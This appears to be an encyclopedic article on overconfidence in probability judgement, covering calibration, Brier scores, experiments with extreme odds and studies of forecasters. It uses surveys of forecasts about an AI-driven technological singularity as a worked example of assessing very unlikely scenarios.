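# Overconfidence in probability judgement and the assessment of very unlikely technological scenarios

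## What it means for a probability to be overconfident

In the study of judgement, overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than one's track record justifies. A forecaster who gives a 95% chance of rain on many days is overconfident if it rains on only 80% of them. So is an engineer who puts the chance of a kind of failure at one in a million when it happens once in a thousand trials. Psychologists study the tendency mostly with quiz questions. Meteorologists took up the problem earlier. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction include a number for its reliability.

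The same concern applies to events that have never happened and so have no record to consult. One is the technological singularity, a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI makes technical progress far faster than before. Some people give it a probability so small that they ignore it. Whether this is justified depends on what such a probability means.

### Probability, odds and log odds

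A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, describes it as a purely internal state, with no "correct" value in reality to compare it with. Two people can look at the same sky and give a 30% and a 60% chance of rain tomorrow without either making a mistake in arithmetic, but they can check the next day whether it rained.

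Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 99% is odds of 99 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The table uses base 10, and the minus signs mark events the person thinks are unlikely.

| Probability that the event happens | Probability that it does not | Odds against it | Log odds of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
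| 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 | −0.95 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 to 1 | −2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | −3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | −4.0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | −6.0 |

In log odds, the step from 1% to one in a million is about twice as large as the step from 50% to 1%. This difference is easy to miss because 1% and one in a million are less than one percentage point apart, and both can be read as "practically never".

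Log odds are the natural scale here because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by its probability if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not coming. Moving from even odds to one in a million therefore requires evidence that is, taken together, about a million times as likely if the event is not coming. Six independent findings would be enough if each were ten times as likely in that case.

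### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If a well-calibrated person gives many claims a probability of 80%, about 80% of them will prove true. The person is overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do.

Lichtenstein and colleagues explain how to draw a calibration curve. A researcher collects many probability judgements on questions whose correct answers are known or soon will be, and groups them by stated probability, for example putting all those between 0.60 and 0.69 together. The researcher then works out the share of correct answers in each group and plots it against the group's average stated probability.

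Suppose a forecaster answers 200 questions with two options each, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. For every question, the forecaster picks an option and says how likely it is to be right. The results, which are invented, might look like this.

| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 65% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
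| 85% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal of the graph. This forecaster's curve starts on the diagonal and falls below it as confidence rises. The stated probabilities in the last two groups are both 15 percentage points too high, but in odds the error in the last group is about twice as large. In that group, the forecaster gave odds of 19 to 1, while the observed frequency corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

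A very low probability expresses high confidence that an event won't happen. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance gives a 95% chance that it won't happen. If such events happen 20% of the time, that person is as overconfident as someone who gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time. At the lower end of the calibration curve, overconfidence therefore appears as points above the diagonal.

Detecting overconfidence takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is seldom enough evidence. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, the 0.7 may still have been reasonable, since about three in ten such claims should be false. But if a judge gives 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent claims and few of them prove true, the judge's probabilities were too high. Even the 40 answers in each group above are few, because a forecaster who is right 80% of the time in the long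 run could easily score between 70% and 90% on 40 questions.

Checking calibration takes far more events when the stated probabilities are near zero. Suppose someone gives each of 10,000 independent events a probability of one in a million, and none of them happens. At the 95% confidence level, that record is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the stated one. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million events with no occurrences. A single occurrence, however, is informative. If one person gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it one in a million, and it happens, then by Bayes' theorem the odds in favour of the first person's view are multiplied by 10,000.

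### The Brier score

The Brier score can be calculated for a single forecast, whereas a calibration curve needs groups of them. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday and a 20% chance on Tuesday, and it rains on both days. The scores are 0.1² = 0.01 for Monday and 0.8² = 0.64 for Tuesday. Their average is 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 that anybody can get by saying 50% every day.

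Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had been tempted to game the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. He added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice those of the version used today. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *r*, the expected score on today's scale is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *r* equals *p*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

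Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A person who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the rainy days from the dry ones. That person would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecaster, who did distinguish the days, scored 0.19.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy later split the score into parts that separate these two virtues. For two-option questions, Lichtenstein and colleagues give the split as

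Brier score = *c*(1 − *c*) + calibration error − resolution,

where *c* is the overall share of correct answers. Calibration error is the average squared distance between stated probability and share correct, group by group, and resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share correct and *c*. The forecaster with 200 answers got 66% right, so the first term is 0.2244. The calibration error comes to 0.0115 and the resolution to 0.0074, for a total of 0.2285. Had the same person said 66% every time, the score would have been 0.2244, slightly better. The forecaster did know something about which answers were safer, and overconfidence cost more than that knowledge was worth.

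A good Brier score is very little evidence that a person can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance, which matters a good deal for improbable scenarios. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are 0.9801 and 0.999998, which are almost the same. Under a logarithmic score, the base-10 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability given to what happened, they would score 2 and 6.

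### Three meanings of the word

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. The first is overestimating one's own performance, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three. About 64% of the empirical studies they found dealt with this error. The second, overplacement, is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. About 5% of the studies dealt with it. The third, overprecision, is being too sure that one's answer is right, and it accounted for 31% of the studies. The usual test of overprecision asks people for a range that they are 90% certain contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*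 that such ranges contain the true value as little as 50% of the time.

These errors need not occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while easy tasks produce the reverse. People can also be overprecise when they are modest about their performance. For example, if a hundred students are each 90% sure they scored below five out of ten, and 20 of them scored above five, they were too certain that they had done badly.

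Someone who dismisses a scenario too confidently is making the error of overprecision. Giving an event one chance in a million expresses great certainty about the answer, not a high opinion of one's own abilities. The evidence needs careful interpretation because the most common experiment does not separate overprecision from overestimation. Moore and Healy point out that in a two-option quiz, being too sure that an answer is right *is* overestimating one's performance on that question. How often people are wrong when they say they are nearly certain is an empirical question.

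### The technological singularity

The reasoning behind the singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that alone does not show that Good was overconfident. "More probable than not" could mean 55%, and claims made at 55% should turn out wrong nearly half the time.

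The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its present name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress getting ever faster, while Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential. Vinge allowed several routes to it, including AI, computer networks and biological improvement of the human mind, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

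Today the word usually refers to the AI route. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in much the same sense, but differed widely over when it might happen and how fast. Programs that improve themselves in limited ways already exist. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two from 2025, but adds that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

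A singularity is a different event from human-level AI, which is roughly AI that does nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people. Good and Vinge both treated human-level AI as an earlier step, though each expected the next step to follow soon. The definition of human-level AI also varies between surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, while an older survey required only that they do "most human professions" as well as a typical person.

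A singularity is also different from human extinction. Vinge listed extinction as one possible result of a singularity, and Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Conversely, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human level.

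The probabilities vary widely with the event being forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about all *occupations* instead of all tasks, the date moved to 2116. Asked whether AI that does nearly all research would make technical progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent answered "even chance". That answer assumes that human-level AI already exists, so it is not the probability of a singularity. The median probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports from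 the same survey.

People often quote probabilities of different AI outcomes as though they referred to the same one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of AI "doom" from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that the word means extinction for some of the people on the list and permanent disempowerment for others. This confusion matters especially when the probabilities are very small. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is as likely as not by 2100, and that a singularity would require it. To put the chance of a singularity by that date at one in a million, they must think it has only a one in 500,000 chance of happening even if human-level AI arrives by then. The same person could consider extinction far less likely than human-level AI without making such an extreme assumption.

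Suppose someone fixes the definition and the date and gives a singularity a one-in-a-million chance. We can't test that number by pooling three million similar forecasts, and if no singularity has happened by the date, that outcome will fit a probability of 1% almost as well. This leaves the question of what would make the number right or wrong.

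## How often people are wrong when they are nearly certain

A single one-in-a-million forecast is almost impossible to check. It is much easier to collect many claims that people were nearly certain of and count how many were false. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein did this in *Knowing With Certainty* (1977) and let people state odds of up to a million to one.

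### The 1977 experiments

The 361 paid volunteers in Experiment 1 answered general-knowledge questions in one of four formats. Some filled in a blank, as in "Absinthe is a ...", and gave the probability that their answer was right. Others read a single statement and gave the probability that it was true. In the other two formats, people saw two possible answers. One group picked the answer they thought likelier and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. The other group gave a probability between 0% and 100% that an answer the researchers had picked was right.

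In every format, people who claimed to be certain were often wrong. Answers they rated 100% likely to be correct were right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the format. In formats that also allowed 0%, answers they rated 0% were right 20% to 30% of the time.

Percentages measure extreme confidence poorly, because people are likely to round anything above 99.5% up to 100%. Experiment 2 therefore used odds. For each pair of causes of death, participants chose the one that killed more people in the United States and stated the odds that they were right, with no upper limit.

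People might give odds that are far too extreme because they don't understand the scale. To test this, the researchers began Experiment 3 with a lecture on how odds relate to probabilities and what it means to be well calibrated. The participants then judged causes of death, as in Experiment 2. Experiment 4 used general-knowledge questions instead.

The table gives the share of correct answers at four levels of confidence, with the number of answers behind each figure.

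| Stated odds of being right | Share correct if well calibrated | Experiment 2: causes of death | Experiment 3: causes of death, after the lecture | Experiment 4: general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 73% of 1,180 | 87% of 319 | 80% of 376 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% of 862 | 84% of 219 | 88% of 334 |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 85% of 163 | 96% of 23 | 92% of 134 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% of 157 | 96% of 47 | 94% of 360 |

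Across the three experiments, people gave odds of a million to one 564 times and were wrong in about 39 of those cases (7%). If those odds had been justified, only about one in 1,800 studies of this size would contain even one error. The actual error rate corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1.

The longest odds did carry some information, since in each experiment answers at a million to one were right more often than answers at 100 to 1. But the stated odds grew 10,000-fold between those two levels, while the odds that matched people's actual accuracy grew only three- to fourfold. In Experiment 2, for example, the matching odds rose from 2.7:1 to 9:1.

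The lecture seems to have made people more cautious. Experiment 3 had far fewer answers at extreme odds than Experiment 2, and the difference is too large to be explained by the smaller number of participants. Those who still gave odds of a million to one had been told what the number meant, and they were wrong on about 2 of 47 answers. That sample is small, and the 96% accuracy at 100,000 to 1 is based on even fewer answers, with one wrong out of 23. The 564 answers at a million to one are also less informative than answers from 564 separate people would be, because each participant answered many questions and a few bold participants could have supplied a large share. These limitations are far too small to explain the gap between the observed error rate of 7% and the one in a million that the odds imply.

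### Deceptive questions

Some questions mislead nearly everyone, and a quiz with many of them will make its participants look worse calibrated than they are. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If people must choose an answer and then give the probability that it is correct, they cannot be perfectly calibrated on such a question, because the lowest probability they can give is 50% and fewer than half of them have chosen correctly.

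Several of the cause-of-death pairs were like this. Many participants thought homicide killed more Americans than suicide, when the reverse was true. Murders get more news coverage and come to mind more easily, so people could be both mistaken and very sure. Fischhoff and colleagues reanalysed their data without the deceptive questions, meaning those that most people got wrong. Among the remaining answers with odds of 1,000 to 1 or longer, about 5% to 7% were still wrong. Well-calibrated people would have been wrong on at most 0.1% of them.

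This correction favors the participants. The researchers identified the deceptive questions by looking at who got them wrong, so removing those questions was bound to remove many of the confident errors. People answering a deceptive question can't identify it that way. It feels easy to them, and they have no obvious reason to lower their odds. The removal is informative mainly because some confident errors remained, so a handful of trick questions could not account for all of them. Researchers later took up the statistical problem of whether the choice of questions inflates overconfidence more generally.

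### Bets

The participants risked nothing by writing down long odds and may not have meant them, so the researchers offered them a bet on their own answers. The bet covered every answer to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or longer. For each of these answers, a chip would be drawn from a bag of 100 white poker chips and 2 red ones. The participant would win a dollar whenever the chip was red and pay a dollar whenever the answer was wrong.

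The chance of drawing a red chip is 2 in 102, or odds of 50 to 1 against. Anyone whose odds were honest and accurate should therefore expect at least to break even, and someone whose million-to-one odds were accurate should expect to win. Most people agreed to play, but it was a bad bet. About 12% of the Experiment 4 answers in the table were wrong, and at that rate a player pays about $12 for every 100 answers and gets about $2 back.

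The bets show that participants sincerely thought 50 to 1 was a safe claim, even though those odds were already much too high. Some of the longest odds may have been only a way of saying "I'm sure", since the bets don't show that anyone who wrote "a million to one" would have staked a thousand dollars to win a tenth of a cent.

Fischhoff and colleagues thought the certainty came from the way memory works. People rebuild much of what they know from fragments and fill the gaps by inference without noticing, so the result feels like a memory. They then judge how sure they are by how clear the memory seems, when they should consider how likely the inferences were to be wrong.

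### Security officials

Unlike the volunteers of 1977, national security officials have a professional reason to judge uncertainty well. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 of them. They were military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners who attended one of four colleges for advanced military education between 2015 and 2023. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and in most classes over 90% of the students took part. The high participation rate matters because a survey of volunteers may attract people who enjoy quizzes.

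Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced 63,130 judgements on more than 250 questions. Most questions were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a smaller but still large error. All nineteen classes were overconfident, as were both soldiers and civilians. Friedman found the same bias in nearly every subset of questions he examined, so a few misleading questions can't explain it.

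Officials gave a probability of 0% or 100% in 6,835 cases, and they were wrong in more than a quarter of them. Fischhoff and colleagues had found a similar error rate among their volunteers almost fifty years earlier. The result was also similar for Austrian entrepreneurs in *"Yes, we know!" (Over)confidence in general knowledge among Austrian entrepreneurs* (2018), who were right on 71.6% of the answers they were 100% sure of.

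Some of the officials answered in words, using the terms that US intelligence agencies recommend. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, so their overconfidence does not come from being asked for unfamiliar numbers. Statements they gave a "remote chance" of being true were true 12% of the time. This second figure, which is more relevant to the dismissal of unlikely scenarios, is much lower than 32%, but few people would call a one-in-eight chance remote. Friedman thinks that people find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, and he tested this with pairs of opposite questions.

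The officials' overconfidence worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain on every question.

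Friedman is clear that his survey results measure first intuitions. Officials presumably take more care over real decisions, and colleagues review their work. Some of the evidence from real assessments differs from the survey results. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found the forecasts *under*confident. Smaller studies of American assessments found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The 57% is therefore better treated as evidence of how reliable a well-informed person's near-certainty is before anyone has checked it. It should not be taken as the accuracy of a "90%" estimate in a finished intelligence report.

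Friedman found that participants in the Good Judgment Project, a multiyear competition in forecasting world events, also did better than his officials. When participants said 95%, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and Minster put the project's overall overconfidence at only about 3%, most of it in the most confident forecasts.

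### Economic forecasters

Quizzes and surveys invite quick answers, but the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects predictions that economists make as part of their jobs. Since 1968 it has asked them about quantities such as economic growth and inflation. They divide 100% among several ranges. For example, an economist might give a 60% chance that growth will be between 1% and 2% and a 25% chance that it will be between 2% and 3%.

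Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). On average, the forecasters were 53% confident and were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. The forecasters are experienced and get regular feedback, and to express 100% confidence they had to assign zero probability to every other range.

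Wishful thinking does not seem to be the cause. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, reports that Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism in the forecasts. The economists were as prone to being too sure of bad news as of good news. Their forecasts show a purer form of overprecision than a two-option quiz can measure.

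The economists' overconfidence depended heavily on how far ahead they were forecasting. Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the uncertainty that forecasters stated in the survey from 1982 to 2022 with the errors they went on to make. His analysis was published on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, and is described in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). Forecasters were overconfident when they looked more than a year ahead, but at less than three months they expected larger errors than they made. Averages over all forecasts, like the 53% and 23%, don't show this difference.

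A likely reason is that forecasters misjudge how much conditions can change over a longer period. Much of the data for the current quarter already exists when they fill in the form. For the year after next, they have to allow for shocks that no one has thought of, and it is hard to know how much to widen their ranges for those.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that W. Ernest Cooke, who had proposed attaching a number to every weather prediction, published the results of 1,951 of his own predictions in 1906. Those he marked "almost certain" were right 98.5% of the time, those he marked as having normal probability were right 93.8% of the time, and those he marked "doubtful" were right 78.7% of the time.

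Some later weather forecasters did worse. In 1951 eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 predictions of rain or snow, and their probabilities were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. A study of 4,138 forecasts from 1962 found overconfidence at both ends of the range, with rain more frequent than predicted when forecasters gave it a low probability and less frequent than predicted when they gave it a high one.

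The US weather service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 (*Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, 1984). Between April 1967 and March 1968 it gathered calibration data from sites across the country, and the results made the forecasters' reputation. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce a quarter of the data, in which each calibration curve is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the period immediately after the forecast and 5 points for the third period ahead. Allan Murphy attributed the improvement over earlier results to years of practice with probabilities and to the fact that these were all real forecasts, whereas some of the earlier ones came from experiments. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation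 and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for temperature as well as for rain.

When an event is loosely defined, the same forecaster can look cautious or rash depending on how the event is interpreted. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made about 6,100 rain forecasts in one year, some for the next six hours and some for the next twelve. It was unclear whether they meant to count a "trace" of rain, which is less than a hundredth of an inch. If traces counted, the six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated and the twelve-hour ones were too low. If traces didn't count, the six-hour probabilities were too high and the twelve-hour ones were very well calibrated.

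### Bridge players

In the card game bridge, one side commits to winning a certain number of rounds, and players constantly have to judge how likely it is to succeed. Gideon Keren asked players for this probability in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987) and found that expert tournament players were very well calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. After the bidding and before the first card, each player privately wrote down the chance that the contract would succeed, which produced 2,318 predictions. Contracts that players thought certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, and those they thought impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time. The error was therefore larger at the bottom of the scale than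 at the top, unlike among Friedman's officials.

In two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 złoty each, depending on their Brier scores. In the other two, the winners of the draw got a flat 100 złoty. Paying for accuracy made no difference. The sums were small, and the players may already have been trying their best, but the result is evidence against the idea that people are overconfident because they don't bother to think. Players trying to make the contract and players trying to defeat it gave similar probabilities, so wanting a certain outcome didn't seem to matter either.

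### What the well-calibrated groups have in common

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players make the same kind of judgement repeatedly. They learn within hours or days whether they were right, and the outcome is rarely in dispute. They also deal with events that are neither very rare nor nearly inevitable, so someone whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time will soon see evidence of the error.

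Feedback alone is evidently not enough to prevent overconfidence, since the Warsaw amateurs learned the result of every contract within minutes and the economists see the official statistics every quarter. Amateurs seldom put a number on their chances, so they have nothing definite to compare with the result. This can't fully explain the difference between them and experts, because experts don't normally write down probabilities during a game either. Experts also know far more about how the unseen cards are likely to be distributed, and some of their judgements are close to calculations.

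Feedback in one task also does not guarantee good judgement in the next. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with the other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted better results than they got.

The good records also cover only probabilities far less extreme than those a confident dismissal implies. Rain forecasters mostly work in steps of 10 percentage points. An average error of 3 points is excellent on that scale, but it doesn't show whether they could tell one chance in a thousand from one in a million. Cooke was unusually good, yet about one in 67 of his "almost certain" predictions failed.

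### How far the results carry over

Most of these studies used questions with two possible answers or forecasts that came due within a year or so. Overconfidence also appears when people fill in blanks or estimate quantities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. There is much less evidence for long horizons. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of two public forecasting sites, notes that few people have made scored forecasts more than about a year ahead. The economists' record suggests that confidence becomes less reliable the further ahead people forecast, but it covers a couple of years at most, far less than a forecast about the end of the century would require.

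The number of possible answers matters for a different reason. In a two-answer quiz, one answer has to be right, so if someone misremembers a fact, the answer they rejected is true, however long the odds they gave against it. An invented scenario may start with much less than an even chance of being true. Most detailed stories about the future are false, so a person who dismisses one for a bad reason will usually still be right.

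The 7% error rate at a million to one doesn't apply to every claim that people dismiss at those odds. A ticket holder who gives a million to one against winning a large lottery is wrong far less than 7% of the time, because those odds come from counting the tickets. The participants in the 1977 study had nothing to count, so they based their odds on how sure they felt. When they felt sure enough to give a million to one, they were right about 13 times for every time they were wrong.

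## How much of the effect comes from noise and the choice of questions

People are wrong about many of the answers they call certain. In the 1990s several psychologists argued that the experiments themselves, rather than a mental bias towards certainty, produced much of this effect. Quiz writers might favour questions that mislead people. Noise, meaning random error in people's judgements, might also make the most extreme answers look too extreme, even if those judgements aren't biased in either direction. Both arguments bear on psychologists' observation in the 1970s that overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are.

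### Hard and easy questions

In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Kevin Dorst found a strong version of it in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), when he showed 200 US residents pairs of large American cities and asked which city in each pair had more people. On pairs that more than 75% of people got right, they were 84.7% confident on average and correct 92.1% of the time. On the harder pairs, they were 75.1% confident on average but correct only 45.2% of the time.

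In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue that much of people's apparent failure to lower their confidence enough on harder questions comes from how researchers measure it. In a two-option quiz, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%. People who get every question right can't be more confident than they are accurate, so any mistake in using the scale looks like underconfidence. For people who get half the questions right, any mistake looks like overconfidence, because they can't go below 50%.

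Luck with the questions has a similar effect. Four groups of people might all be 75% confident and get 75% right in the long run. If two groups happen to get questions that suit them and score 80%, while the other two score 70%, the high scorers will look underconfident by 5 percentage points and the low scorers overconfident by 5, even though all four groups are perfectly calibrated.

Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 data sets from their own laboratory. They used half of each data set to measure how hard the questions were and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that a lucky answer could not count in both. They also estimated how much random error people made in using the scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about 6 points for every 10-point fall in the share of correct answers. After them, it rose by 2 points for the same fall, which was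 not statistically significant. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions, and that mistakes could accumulate when researchers combine them.

### Questions that mislead

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that quizzes contain too many questions with surprising answers, and that this makes sensible people look overconfident. For example, most people wrongly think New York is farther north than Rome. A quiz writer is likely to pick this pair because the answer is surprising, and unlikely to pick Berlin and Rome.

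According to their theory, people who can't recall an answer look for a cue that usually goes with it. Someone comparing the populations of two German cities might consider whether either has a team in the top soccer league. The researchers checked all pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 people in which only one city had such a team, and the city with the team was larger in 91% of them. A person who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. That confidence is well calibrated for randomly drawn pairs, but far too high if a quiz writer has looked for small cities with successful teams.

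To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The 300 questions covered every pair of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 people.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
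| Share correct | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Share correct when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

With random pairs, average overconfidence disappeared, because the students' underconfidence about answers they rated near 50% offset their overconfidence about answers they rated near 100%. Random drawing cut the error rate among answers they called certain from about 28% to about 9%. The theory allows for some of the remaining errors, since people who think they remember an answer don't use cues, and memory can fail.

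The students seem to have known that quizzes are tricky. After every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, their average estimate was only about one answer too low, even though they were far too confident in individual answers. On the random city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by a change of reference class, in which students thought about cities when they judged a single answer but about how they usually did on quizzes when they estimated a score.

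Juslin and colleagues later collected 130 sets of results from two-option general-knowledge quizzes. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or hadn't explained how they chose them. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. People got 72% of the randomly drawn questions right but only 64% of the others, so they were overconfident by 1 percentage point on the random questions and 9 percentage points on the rest. Juslin and colleagues concluded that quizzes of this kind provide little support for a mental bias towards overconfidence.

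### Replies from the defenders of a real bias

Random questions also tend to be easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain why people look better calibrated on them. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) made this objection in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted that random sampling would remove overconfidence however hard the questions were. But in an experiment that Brenner and colleagues cited, people comparing the populations of randomly paired American states were 75% confident on average and got only 68% of the answers right. Brenner and colleagues also examined about 25 data sets with random questions that Juslin and two co-workers had summarised. People were overconfident, by an average of 7 points, in all five data sets where they got no more than 65% right, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78%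 right.

Juslin and colleagues answered by comparing random and selected questions of equal difficulty. In hard sets where people got 65% right on average, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones, so the choice of questions accounts for about half of the overconfidence in hard sets. Juslin and colleagues suggest that the statistical effects described above explain the rest, and say that a real bias should also appear on easy questions. They found no study that used random questions, had more than 75% correct answers and showed significant overconfidence.

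That is a demanding test, because the statistical effects that exaggerate overconfidence on hard questions conceal it on easy ones. A small bias could exist and still fail it. Brenner and colleagues also mention a conference paper by Ariely, Zauberman and Wallsten, which reported overconfidence on randomly chosen questions even after ruling out statistical artefacts. Wallsten's involvement is notable because he had helped develop the argument that noise can look like overconfidence.

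Dorst's participants were also overconfident on questions drawn at random from the 190 possible pairs of the twenty largest American cities. Their average confidence was 79.8%, but only 68.0% of their answers were right. A cue to population that works well across a whole country, such as how well known a city is, may work badly among its largest cities. San Jose, for example, has more people than Seattle, although Seattle is probably better known. Whether people look overconfident can therefore depend on which set of questions a researcher draws from, and nobody has a list of all general knowledge from which to draw a fair sample.

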